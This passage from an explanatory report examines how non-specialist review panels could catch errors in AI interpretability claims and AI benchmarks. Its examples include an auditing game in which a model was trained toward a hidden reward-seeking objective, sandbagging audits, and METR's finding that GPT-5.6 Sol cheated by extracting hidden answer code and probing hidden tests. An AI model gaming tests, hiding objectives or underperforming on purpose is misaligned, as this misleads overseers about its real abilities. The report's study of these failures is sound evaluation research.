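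They measured how much each edit reduced the model's preference for the right name, expressed in log odds. An effect above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average after the edit. They also repeated each edit without the part of the direction that can't affect the rest of the network, like the first number in the small example. For comparison, they tested a direction in the *residual stream*, the shared channel to which all layers add their results.

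| What the edit replaced | Suspect layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| One direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its unreadable part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activity at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction in the residual stream had a similar effect in all three versions, so the search can find something real. In the suspect layer, replacing all of the layer's activity slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name, and most of the single direction's effect came from activity that the rest of the model does not use.

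An outsider might reasonably ask why changing one direction does more than changing the whole layer. But the idea of removing the part of that direction that later layers cannot read comes from knowing how a layer passes on its results.

### What the reply disputes

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Some of them had developed the search method, so they had both an interest in defending it and experience using it. They repeated the GPT-2 experiment and got almost the same numbers, so the dispute is about how to interpret them.

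They argue that the direction in the suspect layer was never a convincing finding, because editing it made the model give the wrong name in only about 4% of cases. They also consider the log-odds measure misleading, because it would show an effect of about 50% if an edit lowered the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%, even though the model's answer would stay the same.

That example is more extreme than the real case. GPT-2 initially gave the right name about 33 times the probability of the wrong one, and an effect of 46.7% would reduce this to between 6 and 7 times. Makelov and colleagues think this is substantial for a single layer, because several parts of a network usually contribute to the same task. But Wu and colleagues are right that anyone who required the edit to change the model's answers would have discarded this direction.

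They also argue that the test rejects good explanations, using the three-number network as an example. Even the direction of the third number, which both sides accept, has an unreadable part, because raising the third number by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. When Wu and colleagues remove this part, the edit moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction seems to fail the test.

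The result depends on whether the direction is rescaled after part of it is removed. Removing part of a direction shortens it. Wu and colleagues calculate the edit with the shortened direction, while Makelov and colleagues rescale it to its original length of one. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the apparent illusion even larger, but the calculation shows that it removes the illusion altogether. The table gives the output when the original output was 1 and the target is 5.

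| Direction edited | Whole direction | Readable part, shortened | Readable part, stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third number, which carries the input | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| First and second combined, which do not | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Both the good direction and the illusory one pass with the stretched version, and the good direction does worse than the illusory one with the shortened version. This small network has a single output, so the readable parts of all directions lie along the same line and the test can't separate them. The example so far can't show whether the test works in GPT-2, where the suspect layer has 3,072 internal numbers and 768 outputs. An outsider with some algebra could have found the slip in the footnote without knowing how to study a language model, because checking it takes only multiplication and a square root.

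The rest of the dispute is harder for an outsider to judge. Makelov and colleagues admit that it is hard to say what the true explanation of a network would be. The suspect layer may really contain two directions that carry the order of the names and normally cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because their argument predicts such directions in many layers, and it would be surprising if all those layers were involved. Wu and colleagues would treat the directions as facts about how the network stores information. Further control experiments are unlikely to settle this, because the two sides disagree about what counts as an explanation.

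### How many errors one question would catch

For both the heat maps and the autoencoders, any panel member could ask what the method would show if there were nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers should ask this routinely. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the photographs.

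A brain scan is divided into many small cubes, and the analysis tests each one. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 1,000 tests will produce about 50 false alarms. The salmon researchers deliberately did not correct for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the mistake by running 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of BERT, an early language model, that had random weights. Parts of the model's activity appeared to track whether a sentence was positive or negative.

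The usual statistical correction removes false alarms of that sort, but other cases need a comparison with random networks. A probe can often tell positive from negative sentences using a random network's activity, because the activity still reflects which words were in the sentence. Accuracy well above chance therefore doesn't show that training had any effect. The paper recommends running the same analysis on perhaps 20 random versions of the network. If training made no difference, the trained network would have a 1 in 21 chance, or 4.8%, of beating all 20. Some versions of this control take almost no computing power.

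Asking the question would have exposed the problems with the heat maps of ordinary photographs and the autoencoder scores. It also works for the edited direction in GPT-2, but only if "nothing" is defined correctly. A completely random GPT-2 could not do the task, so it would have no preference for the name Mary that an edit could change. Makelov and colleagues instead ran the search on a random version of the suspect layer and added the effect of each edit to the real layer's output. The search found a direction with a stronger effect than the original. A non-specialist could have asked the general question, but would have struggled to design that experiment or to notice that the authors had run a less suitable one.

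*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls passing such tests "a low bar". Its main concern is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well. Suppose a trained network can recognise a dog from either its ears or its snout alone. One team hides everything but the ears, sees that the network still classifies the image as a dog, and concludes that it relies on ears. Another team does the same with the snout. Neither result would appear in a random network, so both teams pass the control. To find the problem, someone has to ask what else could produce the same result, and the plausible alternatives depend on the network and the method.

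Comparing a trained network with a random one also doesn't reveal that the autoencoders perform worse than linear probes. It may not reveal whether a network uses the information it has learned, either. For example, a trained network might hold enough information to identify a dog's breed while a random one might not, but this wouldn't show that the breed affects the answer "dog".

The question therefore catches errors in which a pattern comes from the data or the method rather than from training. It may not catch most errors in interpretability. The best-known errors are famous partly because a simple control exposed them, and errors that no simple control can expose are less likely to appear in any list. A panel should still ask the question, because it takes little time and researchers who have never run such a control will have no good answer. The panel should be wary of a long technical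 answer, since even irrelevant technical detail can make an explanation more persuasive.

### Networks with a planted answer

Outsiders can judge a method better when somebody knows the correct answer in advance. In the pictures with two objects, the experimenters decided which object would determine the label, so anyone can check whether a heat map highlights it. A panel could test several methods on the same pictures and count how often each one highlights the correct object, without following the mathematics.

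In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues applied the same principle to a much larger problem. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to behave in whatever way it believed the automated scoring in its training would reward. Four teams who had not been told the objective then investigated the model. Three found it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not find it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applies this kind of test, called an auditing game, to models that deliberately perform below their ability.

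This comes close to the track record that Goldman hoped novices could use. An official who knows what the experimenters planted can see which teams found it, much as anyone in Santa Fe can see whether the eclipse happens. The result can also correct an unfavourable impression of a method. Sparse autoencoders did poorly at detecting harmful requests, but they helped investigators find a hidden objective when the investigators couldn't train a probe for it because they didn't know what to look for.

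A team's success doesn't prove that its tools explain the model correctly. The team may have been unusually skilled, or may have guessed the objective from the model's behaviour and used the autoencoder only to support the guess. Four teams with different access are too few to separate the effect of the tools from the skill of the teams. A fairer comparison would assign tools to many teams at random and include some teams with no interpretability tools.

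A test in which every model has a hidden objective also can't measure false alarms. Suppose a method flags 90% of models with a hidden objective and 30% of those without one. If one model in 20 has such an objective, only about 14% of the flags will be correct. An organiser who tested the method only on models with planted objectives would report 90% and miss the false alarms. The test therefore needs ordinary models too, and the teams must not know which are which.

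Nobody can be sure that an ordinary model has no hidden objective, so it is hard to check what a method finds in one. Objectives that arise by accident may also look different inside a network from those that researchers deliberately train into it. If planted objectives leave unusually clear traces, a method could find every one of them and still miss the accidental kind that worries auditors. An outsider who sees only the score can't tell how similar the two kinds are, and specialists don't yet have enough accidental examples to compare.

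## Which errors in AI evaluations can a non-specialist panel detect?

An AI evaluation is usually easier to check than an explanation of a network, because people with access can inspect the test items, the answer key, the scoring rule and the software that runs the test. The knowledge a reviewer needs depends on which part is wrong. A layperson can find out whether two models were tested under the same conditions, but usually only a mathematician would notice a wrong answer to a research-level math problem.

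### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by the test's organiser, ARC Prize, reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a test. Among other things, it determines what information the model keeps from one move to the next.

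With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The other harness used features OpenAI had designed for its models to preserve hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the effect of these features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness had discarded that model's hidden reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

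Astra's scores also depended on how much reasoning the testers allowed it.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different rows. This hardly matters here, because the gap at maximum effort is 36 points instead of 37, but a careful reader can find this kind of mismatch without training. The same reader could also notice that, with the standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little, though explaining that result would take a specialist.

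ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models on equal terms and the other to see what a model can do with its developer's own tools. Both uses are valid, but comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW in its own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over 7.8%.

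A panel can catch this error by asking whether both models used the same harness. An outsider would have found it much harder to discover that the standard harness lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score. OpenAI's staff discovered this by studying the model's attempts, and they knew how the company trains and deploys its models. They also had an interest in a higher score, so a panel should ask whether rival models got settings that suited them equally well.

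The percentages are easy to misread because they depend on how many moves a model took compared with a human baseline, not just on how many games it solved. ARC Prize says people can solve every game in the test, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. A reviewer who assumed that people score 100% would badly misjudge what 62.7% means, but could avoid the mistake by reading the definition of the score.

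### Deciding what counts as success

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published three very different estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon* (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*).

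GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in this way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. The estimate depends on how METR treats these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
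| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The rule for counting cheating can change a model's measured horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails the other three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30%, so its horizon is shorter than 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer than 16 hours. Leaving out the four cheating attempts gives three successes in six, which puts the horizon at 16 hours.

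How to score attempts in which the model cheated depends partly on what the result is for. A company that wants to know how much work it can hand to the model should count cheating as failure, because it won't get usable work. For someone worried about what the model could do if it tried, that rule may underestimate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it. Another option is to leave out those attempts, but doing so left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

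A layperson can follow this argument and see that an interval reaching 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, rules out very little. Deciding which attempts were cheating is harder because it requires reading the model's code and knowing what the task allowed. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A panel would probably not have considered any of this if METR had published only the 11.3-hour figure.

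METR considers none of the three numbers robust. Its conclusion that the model was not far beyond rivals rests instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve METR's post. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. A panel that can't read the code can still take OpenAI's role into account, as Goldman's novice would.

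### Faulty items in tests that experts had checked

SWE-bench Verified became a standard test of whether AI models can repair software. Each problem comes from a real report of a fault or missing feature in one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives the report and the project's code, and writes a change that must pass tests hidden from the model. To build the benchmark in 2024, OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems from an earlier version, and kept 500.

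OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a February 2026 audit of 138 problems from the benchmark. The company's o3 model had failed to solve any of them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. At least 82 of the problems (59.4%) had serious flaws.

In one audited problem, the task is to make a program take account of Python's type hints, which label the kind of data a variable holds. The hidden tests require a function named "get_annotation", which the description given to the model never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In another problem, the original programmers had fixed three faults at once. The tests check all three repairs, but the description mentions only one. Tests required unstated details, such as a function's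 name, in 35.5% of the audited problems, and checked for extra features in 18.8%.

Anyone can understand these faults once an engineer explains them. But a reviewer who read only the benchmark's paper would learn how its makers chose and checked the problems, and perhaps see a few examples. The faults appear only when somebody compares a problem's description with its tests. Even that isn't always enough, because the engineers who reviewed the problems in 2024 missed these faults. The later auditors had more reviewers for each problem and knew which problems a strong model kept failing. When a sensible repair fails a test, an engineer has a reason to examine the test closely.

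The choice of problems also means that 59.4% is not the error rate for the whole benchmark. The 82 known flawed problems are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The best model had scored 80.9%, leaving about 95 problems unsolved, so the flawed problems could account for most of those.

Some models passed flawed problems anyway, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the project's release notes. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for at least some problems. A non-specialist can ask whether the test items were public before the developer trained the model. But to find out whether a model remembered them, OpenAI needed an automated system that questioned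 each model repeatedly.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated those tasks, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken. Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, identified 249 as broken.

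The engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so the audit can't show how often they would call a sound task broken, or how many broken tasks the filter missed. Anyone can also find an oddity in the numbers by subtraction. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, the models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. This is partly because some tests check too little and accept an incomplete repair. That was the most common complaint for 9.4% of all tasks in the engineers' review, but for only 4.1% in the agents' review.

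Finding the errors in the third case takes more expertise than an engineer has. FrontierMath is a collection of original, very hard maths problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, after human review, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* listed 135 problems that Epoch AI had corrected and 12 that it had removed, together 42% of the original 350.

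A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. A lawyer or an ordinary programmer could not find the errors in these problems by reading them carefully. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the corrections raised models' scores but left their ranking broadly the same. The old version was therefore still fairly reliable for comparing models' mathematical ability, but it was a poor measure of how much mathematics any of them could do.

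A panel doesn't have to inspect every item to learn that a benchmark has problems. If 16.4% of the items are faulty, the chance that a random ten include at least one faulty item is

1 − (1 − 0.164)¹⁰ ≈ 0.83

Inspecting a sample of ten items is only useful if the inspector recognises the faults in it. Someone who notices half of all faults would find at least one in only 57% of such samples.

### Whether a test measures what its name says

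A benchmark with faultless items can still lack *construct validity*, meaning that it measures something other than what it is meant to. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review of this question for AI. The team filtered 46,114 papers from six AI conferences between 2018 and 2024 with a keyword search and an AI model, then had people check the rest. Twenty-nine experts in machine learning and language processing answered a fixed list of questions about each of the 445 remaining benchmarks.

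Almost every paper had a weakness. About a fifth didn't define what they were measuring, and nearly half of the definitions in the rest were contested, as is common for ideas such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, so readers of most papers couldn't tell whether the top model's lead was due to chance.

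Many of these faults are omissions, which a statistician could find in any of these papers without knowing how a language model works. Other faults take more than one kind of expertise to find. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from a mathematics exam in which students can't use calculators. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so the score won't predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which language models find difficult. A reviewer needs to know about both the easy numbers and the models' weakness to see the problem, and a mathematics teacher or an AI researcher might think of only one.

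Another way to check construct validity is to compare benchmarks with one another. If two tests both measure bias, models that do well on one should do well on the other, and scores on both should correlate less with scores on tests of something else. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked this for 56 benchmarks and 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Tests of the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Rankings from tests of different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed about as closely as rankings from tests of the same ability.

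A clear example is BBQ, a set of questions meant to reveal social bias. When models were ranked by their accuracy on BBQ, the ranking looked more like those from reasoning tests than those from other bias tests. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a model, so an official who saw a good score would have no reason to suspect that it might mostly reflect how well the model reasons.

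The comparison doesn't prove that BBQ is invalid. The other bias tests may be faulty, or the benchmarks may use different but reasonable ideas of bias. Desai and colleagues acknowledge the latter possibility for weak correlations in general. Better models may also be both less biased and better at reasoning. But the method needs only a table of scores, so someone who knows how to analyse exam results could apply it without reading any of the models' code.

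### When the outsider is the specialist

Psychologists developed construct validity to test for things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Desai and colleagues adapted their method from a framework that Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published in 1959. Someone who designs exams or personality tests has therefore worked with a technique close to the one under review, which makes them a specialist in evaluation methods even if they have never trained an AI model. An AI researcher who has never designed a test may have less relevant experience.

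Knowing the subject being tested helps a reviewer detect some errors. Some benchmarks use questions from medical licensing exams, and a doctor is better placed than a programmer to judge how relevant the answers are to treating patients. Mathematicians are the right specialists to check the answer key of FrontierMath, but they may not be enough for a related benchmark of 68 open problems, in which a computer checks proofs written in a formal language called Lean. Epoch AI had an AI model translate 18 of the problems into Lean, and warns that its staff are "not Lean experts" and that there may be errors. The computer would accept a correct proof of a badly translated problem, so a reviewer needs to know both the mathematics and Lean.

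Outside experts also miss some errors. A doctor would be unlikely to suspect that a harness was deleting the model's reasoning. Exam designers seldom have to check whether a candidate will fail the same question when it is worded slightly differently. Bean and colleagues recommend testing this because language models are sensitive to wording. Exam designers also don't normally test candidates that have read much of the internet, where the questions may have appeared. None of the studies of benchmarks compares how many faults psychologists, doctors and AI researchers would find in the same evaluation. The nearest evidence is from the Spanish medical journal, where adding a statistician as a reviewer improved papers, often on diseases the statistician knew little about.

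### What checklists catch

A checklist could give non-specialists some of this knowledge, although checklists had mixed results in trials of journal review. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides one for tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. It has one part on reporting and two on validity. The validity parts require that a task be solvable only by an agent with the ability being tested, and that the scoring count a success if and only if the agent has completed the task.

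Applying the checklist to ten popular benchmarks revealed faulty tasks in seven, faulty scoring in seven and limitations in the reporting of all ten. In one test, agents deal with airline customers. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and the test accepted an empty reply as correct. An agent that always returned nothing scored 38%, more than an agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time.

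A layperson could have asked what score an agent would get by doing nothing. This is much like asking what a heat map would show for a random network, but the answer is easier to interpret. Asking it won't reveal every loophole, though. Zhu and colleagues also found that an agent could score 100% on the SWE-Lancer test without completing any task. Finding that kind of loophole probably takes someone who knows how to attack the scoring software.

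*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), an earlier checklist, covers more kinds of benchmark. Its 46 criteria came from published research and from interviews with more than 20 people, including policymakers and developers. Reuel and colleagues scored 24 benchmarks on each criterion, giving 15 points for meeting it fully, 10 for meeting it partly, 5 for mentioning it without meeting it and 0 otherwise.

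Many of Reuel and colleagues' criteria for benchmarks are easy for a non-specialist to check, such as whether the benchmark has a licence, a contact person and a way to report errors. These features make a benchmark easier to use but are little evidence that its answers are right. Another criterion, whether a peer-reviewed venue has accepted the benchmark's paper, can't help a conference panel decide whether to accept it. Reuel and colleagues left out some criteria because they depend on context or are hard to verify. One was whether developers can raise their scores without improving the ability being tested, which is among the first things a panel would want to know.

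A benchmark's score on the criterion of a validated scoring method can depend heavily on who fills in the form. Someone using the checklist in 2024 could reasonably have given SWE-bench Verified full marks on this criterion, because three engineers had reviewed every problem. The later audit found at least 82 serious flaws that the engineers had missed.

### Do different people give the same answers?

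A checklist is reliable only if different users reach similar answers. Reuel and colleagues had at least two members of their own team score each benchmark and then agree on a final score. Three of them had first scored the same benchmark, and they rewrote the guidelines where their interpretations differed. This probably helped, but people who wrote the criteria together should agree more easily than auditors seeing them for the first time. The consensus scores also don't show how far apart the reviewers' initial scores were.

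Bean and colleagues provide better evidence, because two reviewers independently answered the same questions about 46 of their papers. On average, they gave the same answer 68% of the time. To allow for luck, Bean and colleagues used a measure called the Brennan–Prediger kappa, where P is the share of answers that match and k is the number of possible answers:

κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than if reviewers picked at random, with every answer equally likely. The average was 0.524, which the researchers call moderate. But agreement can be high just because one answer is common, as with the grant reviewers who rejected most applications. The table's third column therefore gives the agreement expected from two reviewers who answer at random but say yes as often as the reviewers of all 445 benchmarks did.

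| Question about the paper | Reviewers agreed | Expected from random answers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it compare models with people? | 80% | 56% | 0.61 |
| Does it compare results with similar benchmarks? | 61% | 54% | 0.22 |
| Does it explicitly define what it measures? | 54% | 66% | 0.07 |
| Do its claims fit the scope of its definition? | 93% | 92% | 0.85 |

The reviewers agreed fairly well about whether a paper compared models with people, which they could settle by finding the comparison. They agreed no more often than chance about whether it defined what it was measuring, even though that seems like one of the easiest things to check. This casts some doubt on the finding that a fifth of the papers lacked a definition. Almost all the answers to the last question were yes, so random answers with the same share of yeses would have matched nearly as often, and the kappa of 0.85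 is weaker evidence of reliability than it appears.

These percentages are imprecise because they come from only 46 papers. But Bean and colleagues matched AI specialists to papers in their own areas, and a panel can't assume that non-specialists would agree more often than those reviewers did. It should give little weight to one person's tick on any item that requires interpretation.

Engineers and AI agents each reviewed SWE-bench Pro, and they gave overlapping reasons for 74% of the tasks that the agents had categorized. They identified much the same broad problems but often disagreed about exactly what was wrong with a task.

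Authors have also begun to fill in checklists for their own work. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which introduces a test of whether AI agents can improve on published scientific results, goes through Zhu and colleagues' checklist in an appendix. It describes how the agents are kept away from the test data and how a separate program computes the scores, and names the lack of a comparison with human researchers as the main gap. Anyone can confirm that this comparison is missing, but someone has to examine the software to confirm that the agents can't reach the test data.

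## How can a panel be built to judge beyond its members' expertise?

Many panels have nobody who can examine the software behind a benchmark or the calculation behind a heat map. An organiser can add a methods expert, as the Spanish medical journal did, but there aren't enough such experts for every paper. Alternatively, the organiser can change how the existing members score papers, discuss them and take advice.

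### Teaching reviewers what the scores mean

Reviewers sometimes disagree only because they interpret the scoring scale differently. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, tested whether an 11-minute training video could prevent this. They recruited 75 professors of public health and randomly chose some to watch it. The video explained each score on the NIH's scale, which runs from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor), and warned professors not to mark proposals as they mark students, because a score near the middle means a good proposal, not a failing one.

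Professors who had seen the training video scored 74% for accuracy, compared with 35% for the others. But both groups were scoring four descriptions copied from the NIH's scoring guide, not actual proposals, and an answer counted as accurate if it matched the guide's number. For example, a strong proposal with at least one moderate weakness is a 5. The trained professors had just heard these definitions, so the result mostly shows that they remembered them.

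Agreement also rose, from an ICC of 0.61 (95% interval 0.32 to 0.96) to 0.89 (0.71 to 0.99), but both estimates are imprecise because they are based on only four descriptions. More surprisingly, the experienced reviewers, who had served on an average of 19 panels, felt more familiar with the scale but knew it no better than professors who had never served on a panel.

Sattler and colleagues expect less agreement on whole proposals, where reviewers also differ in expertise and taste. A shared scale would probably add little at an AI conference, because Cortes and Lawrence's adjustment for reviewer strictness barely raised the ICC at NeurIPS. A video about the scale is still worth showing because it takes little effort, but it can't help reviewers recognize an uninformative heat map.

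### Private estimates before and after discussion

The groups that forecast replications for SCORE and for the pandemic study used a form of structured elicitation called the *IDEA protocol* (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). The repliCATS research team adapted it for this purpose.

About five people each read a claim alone and write down the lowest and highest probability of replication they find plausible, then a best estimate and their reasons. They then see one another's numbers and reasons without names, and discuss them with a facilitator, who asks for arguments on both sides but doesn't ask the group to agree. Afterwards everyone privately makes a second estimate, and a formula combines these into the group's answer.

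Each step is meant to prevent a known problem. *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation* (Fraser, Bush and colleagues, 2023) explains that asking for a range should make people think of reasons they might be wrong, although it also cites evidence against asking for the range first. Hiding names makes it harder to defer to a senior colleague. A formula produces the final answer, so the panel can finish without anyone having to give in.

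Discussion improved the forecasts of the 25 people Wintle and colleagues studied. Of their 625 estimates, 254 moved closer to the correct answer, 121 moved further away and 250 stayed the same. People who rated their own expertise lowest improved the most. One participant lowered an estimate from 70% to 50% after the group noticed that a paper's sample size didn't match its reported statistics. The main attraction of discussion for a panel of non-specialists is that only one member has to notice a problem like this for all of them to take it into account.

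However, nobody in that study made a second estimate without a discussion, so part of the improvement may have come from thinking about the claim twice. In the pandemic study, discussion did little to improve the accuracy of individual forecasts.

In Wintle and colleagues' data, when a participant's range for a claim was ten points wider, their best estimate was on average 2.4 points further from the outcome. Participants therefore had some sense of when their estimates were less accurate, and an organiser could send the claims with the widest ranges to a specialist. But these participants had good statistical training, and a reviewer who has never heard of a fault won't widen a range to allow for it.

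A panel's measured accuracy depends on the formula used to combine its members' forecasts. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reports a median accuracy of 68% for the repliCATS forecasts, with a range from 59% to 78% across formulas. With 37 replications, that range runs from 22 to 29 correct answers. An organiser who tries several formulas and reports the best one will overstate how well the panel judges, so the panel should fix its formula in advance.

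Marcoci, Vercammen and colleagues (2022), in *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, want journals to review papers this way, but say that nobody had yet tested whether the benefits would carry over. One obstacle is time, because five people who spend half an hour on a claim use two and a half hours of work, and a paper makes many claims. Another is that nobody can later check the answer to "is this paper good?", so a panel judging a heat-map paper would do better to estimate the probability that the map would look the same for a network with random weights. If none of the five knows why that matters, they will all make the same mistake, and combining their judgments will not correct it.

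### Deferring to the member who knows most

In most mixed panels, members listen to whoever is closest to the topic. *Beyond blind faith* (Lamont, Mallard and Guetzkow, 2006) draws on interviews with 81 people who had served on five multidisciplinary fellowship panels. Panellists considered a decision fair if they had respected each discipline's authority over its own subject, deferred to expertise and accepted that different methods have different standards. These rules gave experts more influence than non-experts. Experts also worked to convince the others that their judgements were disinterested.

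Lamont says in HuffPost's *A Fairness Doctrine For Academia* that panellists see themselves as equals who decide by consensus, yet defer to expertise, and that they settle for "good enough" solutions because time is short.

Deference brings specialist knowledge into the decision, but a panel that defers completely is no more reliable than one reviewer. The NeurIPS committees' scores implied an ICC of about 0.29 for a single reviewer. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of five such reviewers has a reliability of 0.67, which falls back to about 0.29 if four members defer to the fifth. That loss may be justified if only the fifth can see a fatal error, but it isn't if all five can judge the matter, or if the panel defers to someone who knows the paper's topic but not its method.

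The interviews can't show whether deference led to better choices. They were also with panelists in the humanities and social sciences, where a discipline's authority over its own standards may be easier to accept than an AI subfield's authority over a method that nobody has properly tested.

Laypeople on a panel don't always defer to the scientists. *Peer review of health research funding proposals* describes a national funder's first round of grants, in which patients and other stakeholders joined the scientists for the second phase. Only 13 of the 25 proposals with the best scores after that phase had been in the top 25 before it. The patients and stakeholders seemed to score more critically than the scientists, and the two groups agreed closely after discussion. The round had no comparison panel of scientists alone, so some of the change in the rankings may have been noise. Some participants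 also worried about the non-scientists' technical knowledge and spoke of a hierarchy among reviewers, so some of the agreement may have been deference.

### What a meeting does to the scores

Panel discussions, which organisers often hope will bring out what each member knows, usually bring reviewers' scores closer together, according to *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*. The same paper notes that some studies estimate discussion changes the funding outcome for only 10–13% of proposals. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* cites studies in which discussion reduced disagreement within a panel without making the final score more reliable.

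In 2017 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues set up four panels of experienced NIH reviewers to discuss and score the same applications. Members of each panel agreed more after discussion, but the four panels agreed less with one another. Pier and colleagues traced part of this divergence to remarks about how to use the scale, such as "Your comments are meaner than your score" (the paper's title), which led each panel to settle on its own idea of what a score meant.

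Four panels are a small sample, but the result is consistent with the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, where discussion barely changed the correlation between two committees' average scores. An organiser who sees only one panel will notice its members agreeing more and may take that for progress. Sattler and colleagues' video might help, because panels have less to negotiate when everyone learns the scale beforehand.

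### One objection and four good scores

Suppose that five people review a paper on heat maps, and the conference accepts papers with an average of at least 7 out of 10. Four non-specialists like the paper and give it 9, 8, 9 and 8. The specialist gives it 2, because she has run the authors' code on a network with random weights and the maps stayed the same. The average is

(9 + 8 + 9 + 8 + 2) / 5 = 7.2

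and the conference accepts the paper. A score of 1 would have brought the average down only to 7.0, so the specialist could not have stopped it with any score on the scale. The median, which some organisers use to limit the influence of extreme scores, is 8 and ignores her altogether.

Counting her score three times would lower the average to 5.7. But it would also let her raise the average of a paper she overrates, since her 10 and four scores of 5 would average 7.1. A score is also a poor way to convey what she knows, because a 2 might mean that she finds the topic dull.

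A better rule lets any reviewer file an objection that names a specific fault and the evidence that would resolve the objection. The chair can't accept the paper until the authors supply that evidence or someone else who knows the method finds the objection mistaken. In this case, the authors would have to show their maps for a random network. The conference would accept the paper with its score of 7.2 if those maps differed from the originals, and reject it if they didn't.

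A drawback of the rule is that specialists sometimes object to sound papers. Suppose 100 papers have averages above the threshold, and 20 of them have a fatal flaw. If the specialist spots 12 of the flaws and wrongly objects to 8 of the 80 sound papers, different rules lead to the outcomes compared in the table.

| Rule | Flawed papers accepted | Sound papers rejected |
|---|---|---|
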